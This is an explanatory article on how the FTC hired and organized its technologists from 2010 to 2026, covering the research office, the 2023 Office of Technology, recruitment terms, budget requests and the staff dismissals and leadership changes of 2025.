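# Staffing and Hiring of Technologists at the FTC Office of Technology

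## Technologists at the FTC before the office opened in 2023

The Office of Technology is the central team of technologists at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an independent US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. The Commission announced the office on February 17, 2023, after a 4–0 vote. By then the agency had employed technologists for about twelve years, a few at a time and in several units.

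The FTC's consumer protection work rests mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." To protect competition, the agency reviews mergers and challenges conduct that shuts out rivals. It has duties under more than 70 laws, including narrower statutes on subjects such as children's privacy and credit reporting, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's staff memo *Hearing on "Oversight of the Federal Trade Commission"* (2019). The agency's lawyers bring its cases with support from staff economists.

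Many of these cases depend on how a product works. *Building Technical Expertise in the Federal Trade Commission*, a 2019 paper by the policy group Lincoln Network, includes the example of an FTC action accusing Apple of unfairly billing people for purchases their children made on mobile devices. The dispute was mainly about Apple's design, which allowed further purchases without a password for fifteen minutes after someone entered one. Software designers can help judge whether that was reasonable. Other cases require someone to read code or trace where an app sends data, because a privacy policy shows only what a company has promised. Lincoln Network also cited a data security case in which a federal appeals court objected that the FTC wanted a company's safeguards to "meet an indeterminable standard of reasonableness."

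A technologist at the FTC is an employee with technical training who works on investigations, lawsuits and policy. Other staff, under the chief information officer (CIO), maintain the agency's own laptops, networks and databases, so a larger technology budget does not necessarily mean more technologists. Budget documents count staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full time for a year. Two people who each work full time for six months also make one FTE, so the total can differ from the number of people employed on a given day.

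### The chief technologist and the research office

The FTC's first chief technologist was an adviser. Chairman Jon Leibowitz appointed the computer scientist Edward Felten on November 4, 2010, the same day Princeton University published *FTC appoints Princeton computer scientist Felten as chief technologist* (2010). The FTC announced that Felten, already a part-time consultant to the agency, would start full time the following January and advise on "evolving technology and policy issues." Lincoln Network later described the chief technologist, who sat in the chairman's office, as a strategist on industry-wide problems who did not supply expertise for particular cases. It was then arguing for technologists inside the enforcement bureaus, so it had reason to emphasize this distinction. Leibowitz said he expected Felten to help with privacy enforcement as well as policy recommendations.

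In 2012, the Bureau of Consumer Protection set up a standing team, the Mobile Technology Unit. The unit reported on privacy in children's apps and on mobile shopping, according to *FTC Launches Office of Technology Research and Investigation* (2015), from the legal blog Password Protected. The bureau replaced it with the Office of Technology Research and Investigation on March 23, 2015, according to the law firm Hunton's *FTC Forms Office of Technology Research and Investigation*. The new office (OTRI, which the FTC later shortened to OTech) covered a much wider range of subjects, including connected cars, smart homes, payment systems and the transparency of algorithms. Kristin Cohen, who had run the mobile unit, led the new office.

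According to the FTC, Ashkan Soltani, its chief technologist in 2015, said the change added a two-year technology policy fellowship, a research coordinator and a technical internship program. The fellowship and internships were temporary. Mondaq's *FTC Creates Office Of Technology Research & Investigation* quoted the FTC's promise of "additional technologists" for the office, but the FTC's announcement gave no number.

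OTRI's published research best shows what its technologists did. In one study, which the FTC summarized on the office's web page, Phoebe Rouge of OTRI identified 50 shopping sites that appeared to carry "skimming" code, which copies a buyer's card details and sends them to criminals. Over 11 months, thieves used 15 of the payment cards in the study. The first fraudulent charge on each card came 16 to 240 days after its details were entered on a site. That delay matters to lawyers who have to show that a breach hurt people, because victims may see no harm for months. In another test, staff posted realistic personal data on a public text-sharing site, and fraudsters tried to use it within nine minutes.

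Some of the studies found no wrongdoing by the companies involved. Min Hee Kim and colleagues at OTRI gave phone numbers to leading online merchants for two-factor authentication, which checks a login by texting the user a code. They monitored the numbers for two months to see whether the merchants reused them for marketing. They found no marketing calls or messages, and no sign in the web traffic that the merchants passed the numbers on.

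OTRI's part in investigations is much harder to document. The office gave FTC lawyers technical help, investigative assistance and training. Samuel Levine, who directed the Bureau of Consumer Protection, wrote in *Looking back*, the FTC's farewell to OTRI, that the office's contribution to investigations and litigation was essential but confidential. Levine was praising his own bureau's staff, and outsiders have little evidence to check his claim against. As late as June 2021, the office's web page listed five people, including a chief counsel and a research director, but no staff total. It also included an invitation for doctoral students in technical fields to apply as interns.

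### Five technologists in 2019

In April 2019, FTC Chairman Joseph Simons told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the agency had 40 employees working full time on privacy and five full-time technologists, according to The Washington Post's *The Technology 202* (2019). Those technologists made up roughly half of one percent of the agency's staff of about a thousand. The chief technologist post had been vacant for about a year by then.

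Justin Brookman, a former policy director of OTRI, told the Post that these technologists were "stretched" across multiple cases. "With five, it's really hard to meaningfully support the cases they should be doing," Brookman said. Some of the technologists worked outside OTRI, in the Division of Privacy and Identity Protection, the part of the consumer bureau that brings privacy and data security cases. The Post and the committee reported Simons's figure without a breakdown by unit.

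Simons told the leaders of a House committee that the FTC could use another 10 to 15 technologists, who would do research and serve on case teams. He was answering their letter about what the agency could do with more resources, and his reply included no budget line. The Senate appropriations committee had already recommended up to 10 more technologists for the Bureau of Consumer Protection in fiscal 2019. The FTC's formal budget request for fiscal 2020 sought $6 million more than the year before, but according to a House committee memo, the increase was for IT infrastructure, the consumer complaint database and expert witnesses for competition cases.

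The members who questioned Simons in May 2019 differed on how the FTC should get technical expertise. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing record, *Oversight of the Federal Trade Commission* (2021), Jan Schakowsky, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the hearing, criticized Simons for leaving the chief technologist's post unfilled. Greg Walden, the committee's senior Republican, doubted that the FTC could compete for talent with large technology firms moving into the Washington area, and wondered whether there was "a more effective way to get experts to the FTC for unique cases." That is a fair argument for hiring outside experts in specialties needed once in several years, but a weaker one for skills such as tracing data flows, which privacy investigators need repeatedly.

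Lincoln Network also wanted 10 to 15 more technologists, spread through the consumer protection, competition and economics bureaus, close to the cases. It thought they would be most useful for choosing better cases and judging design trade-offs, and said the aim was not necessarily to bring or win more cases.

### Technologists in competition cases

The Bureau of Competition started later, and mostly with lawyers. In February 2019 it formed a Technology Task Force to investigate markets such as online advertising, social networking and mobile operating systems. The FTC (2019) planned for about 17 attorneys, all from existing staff, and one Technology Fellow for technical help. Bloomberg Law's *The FTC Tech Task Force*, an early account, listed 13 lawyers from elsewhere in the bureau besides the group's leaders, with an intellectual property lawyer and the fellow yet to join.

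The job notice for that one technical post, the FTC's *Technology Fellow Opportunity*, describes in unusual detail what a technologist does in an antitrust investigation. The fellow would explain products to lawyers and economists, review technical documents that companies handed over, and test whether a company's technical arguments were plausible. A typical question was whether a firm's control over data, or over its APIs (the interfaces through which one program uses another), kept new competitors out. The fellow would also help work out which remedies were technically feasible. Candidates could be engineers, product managers, executives or academics, and an advanced degree was optional. The term was one year and could be extended for another. Since antitrust cases can run for several years, a fellow might well leave before a case ended.

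Applications closed on August 30, 2019, six months after the bureau announced the task force. On October 1 the group became a permanent unit, the Technology Enforcement Division, and the FTC (2019) described its members as attorneys. The FTC's *Inside the Bureau of Competition* (2020) lists three managers, all lawyers, and 22 other staff in the division as of May 2020. It names the 22 without giving their job titles, so it is unclear how many, if any, were technologists. It also describes the division as working with technologists elsewhere in the Commission. The division, then, was mainly a team of antitrust lawyers who specialized in technology companies.

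### The 2021 hiring call and the AI Strategy Group

Recruitment became more public in 2021, the year Lina Khan became chair. The FTC advertised for technologists, researchers, engineers and content strategists, a recruitment drive that the trade publication Digiday covered in *Now hiring*. Recruits would join small teams with people from OTRI and the Office of the Chief Technologist, and work with FTC attorneys on investigations. The agency particularly wanted people who knew advertising technology, AI, misinformation, privacy and social media.

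Erie Meyer, the chief technologist, linked the call to a change in how the agency investigated companies. At PrivacyCon, the FTC's annual research conference, Meyer said the agency was moving away from "a legalistic approach to addressing data abuses." Investigations would draw on privacy engineers, designers, financial analysts and product managers, because a company could satisfy an order on paper without changing what its products did. Meyer cautioned that the change "won't happen overnight." The call described the kinds of people the agency wanted but set no public target for how many. Meyer later moved to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Stephanie Nguyen became acting chief technologist in October 2021 and later took the post permanently with the title of chief technology officer, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Khan Appoints New Chief Technology Officer & Public Affairs Director*.

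Khan also brought in outside scholars. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) dates the announcement to November 19, 2021. Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West came from the AI Now Institute, a research center then at New York University, and Olivier Sylvain came from Fordham University's law school. The FTC described them as part of an "informal AI Strategy Group" that would work with the chief technology officer and the agency's technologists. Whittaker had founded a research group at Google and helped start a network that measures internet performance. The other three had trained in law, communication or the social study of the internet. The group advised Khan on AI policy, but its members were senior advisers, and their arrival did little to increase the number of people who could do technical analysis of apps for case teams.

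### The fiscal 2023 request

In March 2022 Khan sent Congress the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2023 Congressional Budget Justification* (2022). The FTC asked to increase its staff from 1,140 to 1,440 full-time equivalents (FTEs) and its budget from $351 million to $490 million. It divided the 300 new FTEs among its existing bureaus and offices, with no line for a technology office.

Technologists came under the Office of Policy Planning, which develops long-range policy and advises staff on novel cases. The FTC wanted 25 more FTEs there for technologists, data analysts and financial analysts, but did not say how many of each. It wanted another 17 FTEs in the Office of the Executive Director for work that included moving the agency's IT services to the cloud and improving its information systems. The combined total of 42 is therefore much higher than the number of technologists the agency was seeking.

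The FTC also requested $2 million for technology consultants "to bridge capacity needs until technologists are hired" in Policy Planning. It had budgeted $65.4 million for the 300 new FTEs, or about $218,000 each, so $2 million would have paid for roughly nine of them for a year.

The case for permanent staff was partly financial. Competition lawsuits depend on expert witnesses, usually economists or people with long experience in an industry, and the FTC reported that projected spending on them had sometimes reached five times the available budget. In-house analysts and technologists could take over some of the early work that an expert's support staff normally does. The agency still wanted $15 million for expert contracts in competition cases and said that staff could not replace most of that spending.

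The other argument for hiring technologists as employees was that they build up knowledge from one investigation to the next and the agency keeps it, whereas a consultant leaves when the contract ends. Before 2023 the FTC had few such employees, and they were divided among the chair's office, the consumer protection bureau and the competition bureau. The agency had about ten technologists when the Office of Technology opened. In the launch post, *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*, Nguyen wrote that the agency could no longer "rely solely on a case-by-case approach to engaging experts."

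## Recruiting for the new office, February 2023 to January 2025

Stephanie Nguyen, the first head of the Office of Technology, set out to hire about 12 people. She told Popular Science in *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy* that this would roughly double the number of technologists at the FTC. Officials told The Washington Post that the agency had 10 at the time, according to an extract in Slashdot's *FTC Launches New Office to Investigate Tech Companies, Seeks Tech Researchers*, so the hires would bring the total to about 22.

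Nguyen's background was in design and research. According to the FTC, she had worked at the U.S. Digital Service, a White House unit that builds online government services. She had also been a researcher at the MIT Media Lab and at Consumer Reports, where she studied topics including fees in food delivery apps and privacy in mental health apps.

Commissioners from both parties supported the office. FedScoop's *Federal Trade Commission launches an Office of Technology* reported that Christine Wilson, the only remaining Republican commissioner, voted for it days after announcing plans to resign because she believed the agency was exceeding its legal authority.

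The group would have been a small part of the agency even at twice the size. Ten technologists were 0.9% of the 1,140 FTEs in the FTC's fiscal 2022 budget. Twenty-two would have been 1.7% of the roughly 1,315 people the agency employed when fiscal 2025 began in October 2024. The agency's next chairman, Andrew Ferguson (2025), gave Congress that headcount.

The FTC does not appear to have published a count showing whether it reached 22. The closest figure is from *The Great Doing*, a June 2024 speech to a computing conference in Rio de Janeiro, in which Nguyen (2024) described the team as "about a dozen of the best technologists in the country."

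It is unclear from the speech whether that dozen included any of the 10 technologists the agency had in early 2023. Those 10 worked in several parts of the agency, and in the FTC launch post Nguyen expected the new office to keep working with the technologists in the bureaus. If the 10 stayed where they were, and the dozen were all new, the total in 2024 was probably close to 22. But if most of the 10 had moved into the new office, the dozen included them, and the agency had gained only a few people.

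### The skills the office wanted

Nguyen's launch post listed the fields in which the office was hiring and, separately, the work it expected to do. Nguyen told Popular Science that the office also needed people who knew advertising technology or augmented and virtual reality. Most of the skills the office wanted match a task in the post fairly easily.

| Skill | Related work in the launch post |
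|---|---|
| Security engineering | Requiring companies to use login checks that resist phishing |
| Software engineering | Explaining technologies such as blockchain to staff who work on bills in Congress |
| Data science | Working out how companies collect and sell location data, and how that may harm people |
| AI and machine learning | Testing sales claims about AI products; assessing automated teacher evaluations that affect pay and tenure |
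| Human-computer interaction | Examining designs that hold children's attention and can harm them |
| Advertising technology | Following changes in digital advertising and their effects on privacy and competition |
| Augmented and virtual reality | Understanding the new kinds of data that immersive devices collect, and what companies infer from them |

In Marketplace's *How the FTC's new technology office will regulate Big Tech* (2023), Nguyen said the office wanted people with technical knowledge who could also explain complex information to non-specialists, find the key facts in dense documents and understand how a business makes money.

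Those abilities matter because much of an investigation involves asking a company for information and making sense of the reply. The FTC asks through civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Nguyen gave the example of software that sets prices. A technologist could help lawyers demand the inputs, variables and parameters of the pricing model, then help them understand what the company sent back. Without that help, lawyers might ask too general a question and get an accurate answer of little use.

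By mid-2024 the team was more varied than the launch list suggested. In Rio, Nguyen described four members. One was a software engineer and journalist who had built an iPhone version of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity and location. Another was a data journalist who had reported on discrimination by algorithms. The others were a mathematician who had studied online advertising and a technologist who had simplified income checks for food stamps. The FTC's (2025) summary of its technology work under Lina Khan also listed investigative journalists among the office's experts, along with privacy engineers, data scientists and user experience researchers.

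### Applications, pay and length of service

The FTC recruited mainly through its jobs page, where a notice titled *We're hiring* advertised posts for "Technologists in Residence." Applicants emailed a résumé to a dedicated address. They did not need the long résumé usual for federal jobs, but the FTC asked for more detail on past projects than a private employer might expect. Successful candidates had to be US citizens and pass a background check.

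The FTC described the posts as senior but formally required only one year of specialized experience in software engineering, design, product management, or technology research and policy. It gave no federal pay grade. Salaries would depend on experience, up to $191,900.

The appointments were temporary, lasting up to two years, and the agency could extend them for two more. After four years, technologists could not move into another appointment from the program, and their service gave them no right to a further federal job. The notice cited a hiring authority in section 213.3102(r) of the federal personnel regulations, which allows agencies to hire for fellowships and similar programs outside the ordinary competitive civil service.

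The FTC also planned a virtual booth at a job fair for AI specialists interested in government work, and it directed people early in their careers to Coding it Forward, a paid ten-week summer fellowship. Applicants could let the FTC share their résumés with other agencies that had similar jobs. Several of those agencies were also recruiting. In March 2024, a group of federal and state bodies issued statements on building technical capacity, which the FTC said included "actively hiring technologists." The FTC's Office of Technology released a staff report on the subject the same day.

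Nguyen's conference talks introduced the office to likely recruits and also discussed how researchers could help the agency. In Rio, Nguyen urged researchers to contribute to the agency's work and mentioned that a few people outside government had written in, confused by its public comment process. At a meeting hosted by Carnegie Mellon University in September 2024, Nguyen suggested that researchers study the FTC's complaints and orders to learn what kind of evidence helps it bring a case.

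Pay was the obvious difficulty. When Marketplace asked how the government could compete with private employers for talent, Nguyen answered that the work would attract people because they would tackle hard problems that affect the public. That may well persuade someone to spend two years at the FTC, but it is less convincing for an engineer who wants a long career there, which the notice did not offer.

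### What technologists added to security orders

Data security is the clearest public example of technical staff shaping the FTC's legal work. When the agency settles a case, it usually issues an order listing what the company must do. Nguyen's team presented its approach to data security at an open Commission meeting on December 14, 2022. On February 1, 2023, Alex Gaynor, a technologist on the team, published a post on the FTC's technology blog about security principles for addressing the underlying causes of risk in complex systems, rather than dealing with failures one at a time.

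A criminal can defeat multi-factor authentication that uses texted codes by setting up a fake login page, tricking someone into entering both their password and the code, and using them at once. A physical security key prevents this because it works only with the genuine site. An order that requires a phishing-resistant method therefore blocks this type of attack, while one that requires "reasonable" security lets the company decide whether text messages are good enough.

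Nguyen's launch post linked this work to the FTC's case against Drizly, an alcohol delivery company whose security failures exposed the data of 2.5 million people. According to the post, the team was helping the agency to require measures such as phishing-resistant authentication and a published data deletion schedule that the company must follow. Such a schedule reduces the amount of data that thieves can steal. The FTC's January 2023 orders against Drizly and the education company Chegg both included deletion schedules.

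Nguyen (2024) gave further examples in the Carnegie Mellon talk, *Breaking the Cycle*. The FTC's order against CafePress, an online retailer, named authenticator apps and security keys as acceptable authentication methods. Orders against several companies, including Twitter, required them to encrypt and authenticate their systems, which makes it harder for an intruder to move between parts of a network. An order against Cerebral, a telehealth company, limited data storage to the "shortest time necessary" for the data's original purpose.

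Requirements like these are easier for a company to follow and for the FTC to check. They also partly address an appeals court's objection to an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness" in an earlier data security case. But the Drizly and Chegg orders came before the Office of Technology opened, so they show what technologists already at the agency could do rather than the results of the 2023 recruitment. Nguyen also noted that FTC data breach orders had always aimed at underlying causes. Orders do not record who drafted each clause, so it is hard to separate the engineers' contribution from the lawyers'.

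### The budget for new posts

The FTC sent Congress its next budget request on March 13, 2023, less than four weeks after opening the office. The *Fiscal Year 2024 Congressional Budget Justification* (2023) requested $590 million, up from $430 million, and 310 more FTEs. The FTC wanted 106 of them for the Bureau of Competition, 62 for the Bureau of Consumer Protection, 37 for the Office of the Executive Director, 30 for the Office of Policy Planning, and smaller numbers for nine other units.

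The Office of Technology was not on that list. The FTC described the office's duties in a later chapter on support functions but gave no staffing figure there either, so the request contained no number for the new office that Congress could approve or refuse. The FTC may still have wanted more technologists. The 13 entries on the list add up to 307, three short of the total. The FTC also said that the new posts in both enforcement bureaus would partly serve to improve its understanding of "quickly evolving technological issues," and those posts could have included technologists.

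The FTC budgeted $70.8 million for the 310 FTEs, or about $228,500 each. At that rate, a dozen technologists would have cost $2.7 million a year, less than 2% of the increase the agency was seeking. It wanted an extra $15 million for expert witnesses in competition cases, over five times the cost of the technologists.

Congress did not grant the increase. In May 2024 Khan asked a House subcommittee for $535 million for fiscal 2025, $109 million more than the current budget, according to Auto Remarketing's *FTC seeks additional annual funding for employees & IT resources*. The fiscal 2024 budget was therefore about $426 million, slightly less than the year before. The FTC had estimated it would need another $17.6 million to cover pay raises and other rising costs at its existing staffing level. After that, it could add technologists only by filling vacancies or spending less on something else.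 The first hires probably depended on the fiscal 2023 budget, which Congress had raised to $430 million shortly before the office opened.

The fiscal 2025 request specifically asked for more Office of Technology staff, including software engineers, user experience designers, product managers and technology researchers, according to passages quoted in the Revolving Door Project's *Federal Understaffing Spotlight* (2025). But the whole agency was now seeking only 55 more FTEs. The National Law Review's *Proposed FTC Budget Signals Continued Enforcement Initiatives* (2024) reports that 20 were for the Bureau of Competition and three for the Bureau of Economics. Another 10 were for work on privacy and AI in advertising, according to IAPP's *FTC outlines enforcement needs in FY25 budget request* (2024), so the technology office stood to gain a modest number at most.

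House Republicans objected to even this smaller request. David Joyce of Ohio, who chaired the subcommittee, called it "a dramatic increase in funding" for an agency whose work worried many members of Congress, according to BioWorld's *US FTC meets reality on budget request amid overreach concerns*. Chuck Edwards of North Carolina expressed "shock" that any agency would ask for so much more, according to Steidler (2024), *FTC Budget Ask and Chair Get a Cordial House Hearing*. In *The FTC's FY 2025 Budget Request*, Paul Steidler, who writes for the Lexington Institute think tank, called the proposal "audacious" for an agency with controversial policies and widespread morale problems.

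These critics objected to the agency's overall growth and its direction under Khan, and their reported comments did not single out technologists. Their view still affected the new office, because Congress kept the fiscal 2025 budget at $425.7 million, according to the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*. With no extra money, technologists were in effect competing with lawyers and economists for positions.

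### Employees or outside experts

In Popular Science, Tejas Narechania, faculty director of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology, gave a reason for the FTC to employ technologists despite that competition, instead of hiring experts for particular cases. With its own specialists, the agency could apply its own knowledge "rather than relying on the very entities it's supposed to be scrutinizing for information."

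Outside consultants, like employees, can provide expertise independent of the company under investigation. But employees have the advantage early on, when lawyers are still deciding whether there is a case and what to ask for. An agency is unlikely to hire an expert witness at that stage, while technologists on staff can look at a product the same week and suggest questions. Nguyen told Marketplace that the office was setting up regular points of contact with both enforcement bureaus to sort through casework.

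Even with technologists on staff, the FTC still depends on companies for facts. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to send companies mandatory questions for a study. Nguyen led that study and another on the use of personal data to set individual prices, according to the Center for Law and the Economy's *Stephanie Nguyen*. Technical staff could make the questions in such studies harder to evade and notice when a company's answer was incomplete.

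Employees could replace only some of the outside experts. A software engineer, for example, cannot do an economist's market analysis in a competition case. The agency expected its technologists to help find outside witnesses and sometimes to testify themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Office of Technology*, the FTC aimed in its fiscal 2025 request to reduce its reliance on consultants.

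The FTC had also argued that employees carry what they learn from one investigation to the next. That argument was weakened by the terms of the new jobs, which required a Technologist in Residence to leave the program after four years at most. The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020 and was still pursuing the case in January 2025. Someone hired on these terms when the lawsuit began would already have left. Nguyen wanted the office to develop methods that it could reuse across cases, and written methods can stay in use after the people who devised them leave. To pass on the rest of what they knew, departing technologists would need to overlap with their successors, which required money for steady hiring.

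## Departures and new leadership, January 2025 to December 2026

Jake Denton succeeded Stephanie Nguyen as the FTC's chief technology officer. He announced his appointment on X on February 10, 2025, three weeks after Andrew Ferguson became the agency's chairman. Denton had graduated from American University in 2021 and worked on technology policy at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief*. The financial disclosure in ProPublica's *Jake J. Denton* lists his Heritage position as research associate.

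Denton had called on Congress to pass AI legislation and argued for a larger US role in setting international AI standards. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) quoted an essay in which Denton accused large technology companies of exploiting "anemic enforcement of antitrust law to kill competition." Axios counted Denton, the general counsel and the directors of both enforcement bureaus among several new officials skeptical of those companies. The FTC was then suing Amazon and Meta and investigating Microsoft. Denton owned between $1,001 and $15,000 of stock in each of the three companies and sold the shares on March 11.

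The office therefore still had a leader interested in its main subject. But Nguyen had designed and researched digital products, while Denton's experience was in policy, so the office would rely more on the rest of the team for technical judgment.

### The dismissals of February 2025

The new administration was already trying to reduce the federal workforce. On January 28 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, offered federal employees a "deferred resignation," which let them stop working and be paid until September 30. Marx and Vasant (2025) reported in *FTC unsure about impact of federal employee buyout offer* that about 65,000 employees across the government had accepted by February 10, but the effect on the FTC was still unclear. On February 13 the administration told agencies to dismiss almost all probationary staff who still lacked civil service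 protection, according to Megerian and Price (2025).

On February 28, 2025, the FTC dismissed about a dozen people from the Bureau of Competition, the Bureau of Consumer Protection, the Office of Public Affairs and the Office of Technology, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff*. Nextgov relied on unnamed sources and did not report how many people each office lost, and the FTC declined to comment. PYMNTS's *Antitrust Staff Among Those Laid Off in FTC Workforce Reduction* (2025), citing The Verge, reported that the agency had dismissed "at least a dozen" probationary employees.

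The Office of Technology had about a dozen technologists in mid-2024, less than 1% of the FTC's staff, so losing two would have cut the team by about a sixth.

Recent hires were the most exposed to dismissal because probationary employees, those in the first year or two of a post, have fewer rights to challenge it. Protection depends on time in the job, so an engineer with 15 years in private industry can have as little as a new graduate. The Office of Technology had opened only two years earlier, so nearly everyone it had recruited from outside the government had served less than two years.

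The FTC does not seem to have dismissed all its probationary staff. It had grown by 75 FTEs in fiscal 2024 alone, so many more than a dozen people were probably still on probation. How it chose whom to dismiss is unknown.

The legal basis for the dismissals was also in doubt. On February 27, the day before the FTC acted, Judge William Alsup ruled in California that OPM had no authority to order other agencies to fire people. OPM then revised its guidance to say that it had not been ordering the firings, which left each agency responsible for its own decisions.

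On March 13, two judges ordered agencies to reinstate fired probationary employees. ABC Audio's *Judge order fired probationary federal employees reinstated* (2025) lists the six departments covered by Alsup's order, and the FTC is not among them. Judge James Bredar, in Maryland, ruled that 18 agencies had fired probationary employees unlawfully, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Reinstates Fired Probationary Workers After Judge's Order* (2025). Tully Legal noted that his order did not cover anyone dismissed after a "good-faith, individualized determination."

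The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau brought its probationary employees back within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Brings Back Probationary Employees After Judge's Ruling* (2025). It is unclear whether Bredar's order covered the FTC, which does not appear to have announced any reinstatements. The Verge's *The FTC is being hit by terminations* reported that the national union representing FTC staff was pursuing legal claims and grievances over probationary dismissals across the government.

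### Ferguson's case for a smaller agency

In early April, two staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting group, moved into the FTC. An agency spokesman told Axios (2025) that they would begin with wasteful contracts and grants and were not looking at personnel "yet." They arrived about five weeks after the February dismissals, and PYMNTS reported no direct link between those dismissals and DOGE.

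Ferguson defended deeper cuts before a House subcommittee in May. The FTC was reducing its workforce by about 200 people, or 15%, to correct "bloated" spending that had raised its staff above 1,300, according to MLex's *US FTC faces further cuts to fix 'bloated' spending, Ferguson tells Congress*. The FTC's funding and staffing figures show that the agency had grown quickly after 2022.

| Fiscal year | Funding (millions) | FTEs |
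|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $376.5 | 1,119 |
| 2023 | $430.0 | 1,217 |
| 2024 | $425.7 | 1,292 |
| 2025 | $425.7 | 1,225 |
| 2026 | $383.6 | 1,100 requested |
| 2027 | $426.7 requested | 1,183 requested |

The budget figures support part of Ferguson's argument. In fiscal 2024 the FTC committed about $453 million, some $27 million more than Congress had appropriated that year, and covered the difference mainly with money left over from earlier years. It could do this because its appropriations do not expire, but not indefinitely. The FTC calculated that its new funding for fiscal 2025 would pay for 1,183 FTEs and leftover money for another 52. It had about 1,315 employees at the start of that year, so it had to shrink or find more money.

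The FTC's fiscal 2026 request was $42.1 million below its existing funding and would pay for 1,100 FTEs, 83 fewer than that funding could support. Overspending does not explain the lower request. In a June 2026 interview with MLex (2026), Ferguson gave a political reason, calling it "an indication that Republicans were not happy with the direction of the FTC."

Democrats at the May 2025 hearing asked how Ferguson could reconcile the cuts with his praise for the agency's staff, whom he had called "the lifeblood of the FTC." Ferguson answered that poor decisions by the previous leadership had left resources thin, Axios reported. Axios added that the FTC had long been short of money and could struggle against large companies with teams of lawyers.

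The FTC's savings in fiscal 2025 came mostly from contracts. Spending on advisory and assistance services fell from $92 million to $73 million, while spending on pay and benefits barely changed, at about $293 million. Staff who accepted deferred resignation would have stayed on the payroll until the fiscal year ended on September 30, so some of the savings from their departures would appear only in fiscal 2026. For the same reason, the 1,225 FTEs may include people who had stopped working months earlier.

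### Technical staff in the budget requests

One of the two technical items in the FTC's fiscal 2026 budget request was $3.2 million for storing and analyzing large data sets. The FTC said its own servers were too small for current investigations and its data was growing by 15% a year, so it wanted to move more of that data to cloud services. The money was for computing capacity, and the FTC would still need people who could decide what to look for in the data.

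The other item was $10 million to enforce the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove nonconsensual sexual images within 48 hours of a victim's request. This included $6 million for systems to hold sensitive evidence and $4 million for 19 FTEs. That is more people than Nguyen's whole team in 2024, but the FTC did not say what kinds of staff they would be. Some of the work, such as testing whether a platform's removal process works, would suit technologists, but other parts could go to investigators, lawyers or IT staff.

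The FTC was still recruiting for this work in April 2026, a month before platforms had to comply. It told a Senate committee that it was "actively seeking relevant personnel" with suitable skills, but gave no number (*Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission*, 2026).

In its fiscal 2026 budget request, the FTC described the Office of Technology in one sentence and did not give the office's staffing or budget. The office probably falls under "support," a category that would shrink from 294 FTEs to 289, while the staff assigned directly to consumer protection and competition work would fall by 78. But support covers so many offices that the small reduction reveals little about the number of technologists.

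A separate line in the consumer protection budget, "Litigation Technology and Analysis," was to fall from 38 FTEs to 36. The FTC did not say how many of those employees were technologists either, and the figure does not measure the size of the Office of Technology.

Congress approved the full reduction, giving the FTC $383.6 million for fiscal 2026. On April 3, 2026, Ferguson asked to reverse the cut. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* sought $426.7 million and 1,183 FTEs. It named the Office of Technology only in a list of offices that support the three bureaus, and again gave the office no budget line.

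In its Senate testimony 12 days later, the FTC listed its three bureaus and the Office of Policy Planning as the four components that carried out its work. The list did not include the Office of Technology. This omission is weak evidence of the office's standing, because the list also left out the Office of the General Counsel, which represents the agency in court.

Explaining the 2027 request in the MLex interview, Ferguson said the agency needed economists, lawyers and paralegals for its lawsuits and new rules. Ferguson also described the cost of storing and analyzing "terabytes and terabytes of data," even in cases that seemed straightforward. The FTC planned to save on expert witnesses by training its own economists to testify. Under Khan, the agency had made a similar case for employing technologists, who could take over some of the work of outside consultants. Ferguson was giving examples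 and did not rule out hiring technologists, but did not mention them.

### The office after Denton

Denton had left the top post by December 5, 2025, when the FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025) listed Ian Mason as acting head of the Office of Technology. The FTC does not appear to have said when or why Denton left. The most recent public confirmation of who was in charge is from January 2026, when the office's web page still listed Mason as acting chief technology officer.

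By then, Mason was one of seven acting heads on the FTC's organization chart, along with the leaders of the Bureau of Economics and the Office of Policy Planning. An acting head is in a weaker position to recruit people for two-year appointments because a permanent successor may want a different team.

The January 2026 page included a standing link to "view our open positions" and a statement that the office "will facilitate the onboarding of technologists" with a wider range of training. This shows that the office still existed and that its official purpose included hiring. The link does not establish that a technologist's post was vacant or that the FTC had money to fill one.

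The founding team could shrink through expiring appointments as well as dismissals. A Technologist in Residence who started a two-year appointment in mid-2023 would have reached the end of it in mid-2025 unless the FTC extended it. Such departures would attract little notice.

Nguyen has since worked with state enforcers, who bring their own consumer protection and antitrust cases and can benefit from methods that Nguyen's team developed in Washington. The FTC also benefits when it shares a case with a state, but it can no longer assign Nguyen to its own investigations. In a June 2024 speech, Nguyen had thanked Amritha Jayanti, Alex Gaynor and Noam Kantor by name for making the office's work possible. An office of about a dozen people could lose much of its experience if a few at that level left.

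The FTC also lost its chief information officer, Mark Gray, who was in charge of its internal systems. He resigned in July 2026, according to *Mark Gray Resigns as FTC CIO* (Bennet, 2026). GovCIO Media's *FTC CIO Mark Gray Departs After 6 Years* reported that he had also been the agency's chief data officer and chief AI officer. The chief information officer's job is separate from Mason's, but the two overlap in practice because technologists cannot examine large sets of company data unless the agency has somewhere secure to store and process them.

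The administration had meanwhile begun recruiting engineers for the whole government through a program called Tech Force. By November 2026, the program had brought in about 500, half its initial goal. It is unclear whether any went to the FTC, and any who did might be working on the agency's own systems rather than its cases.

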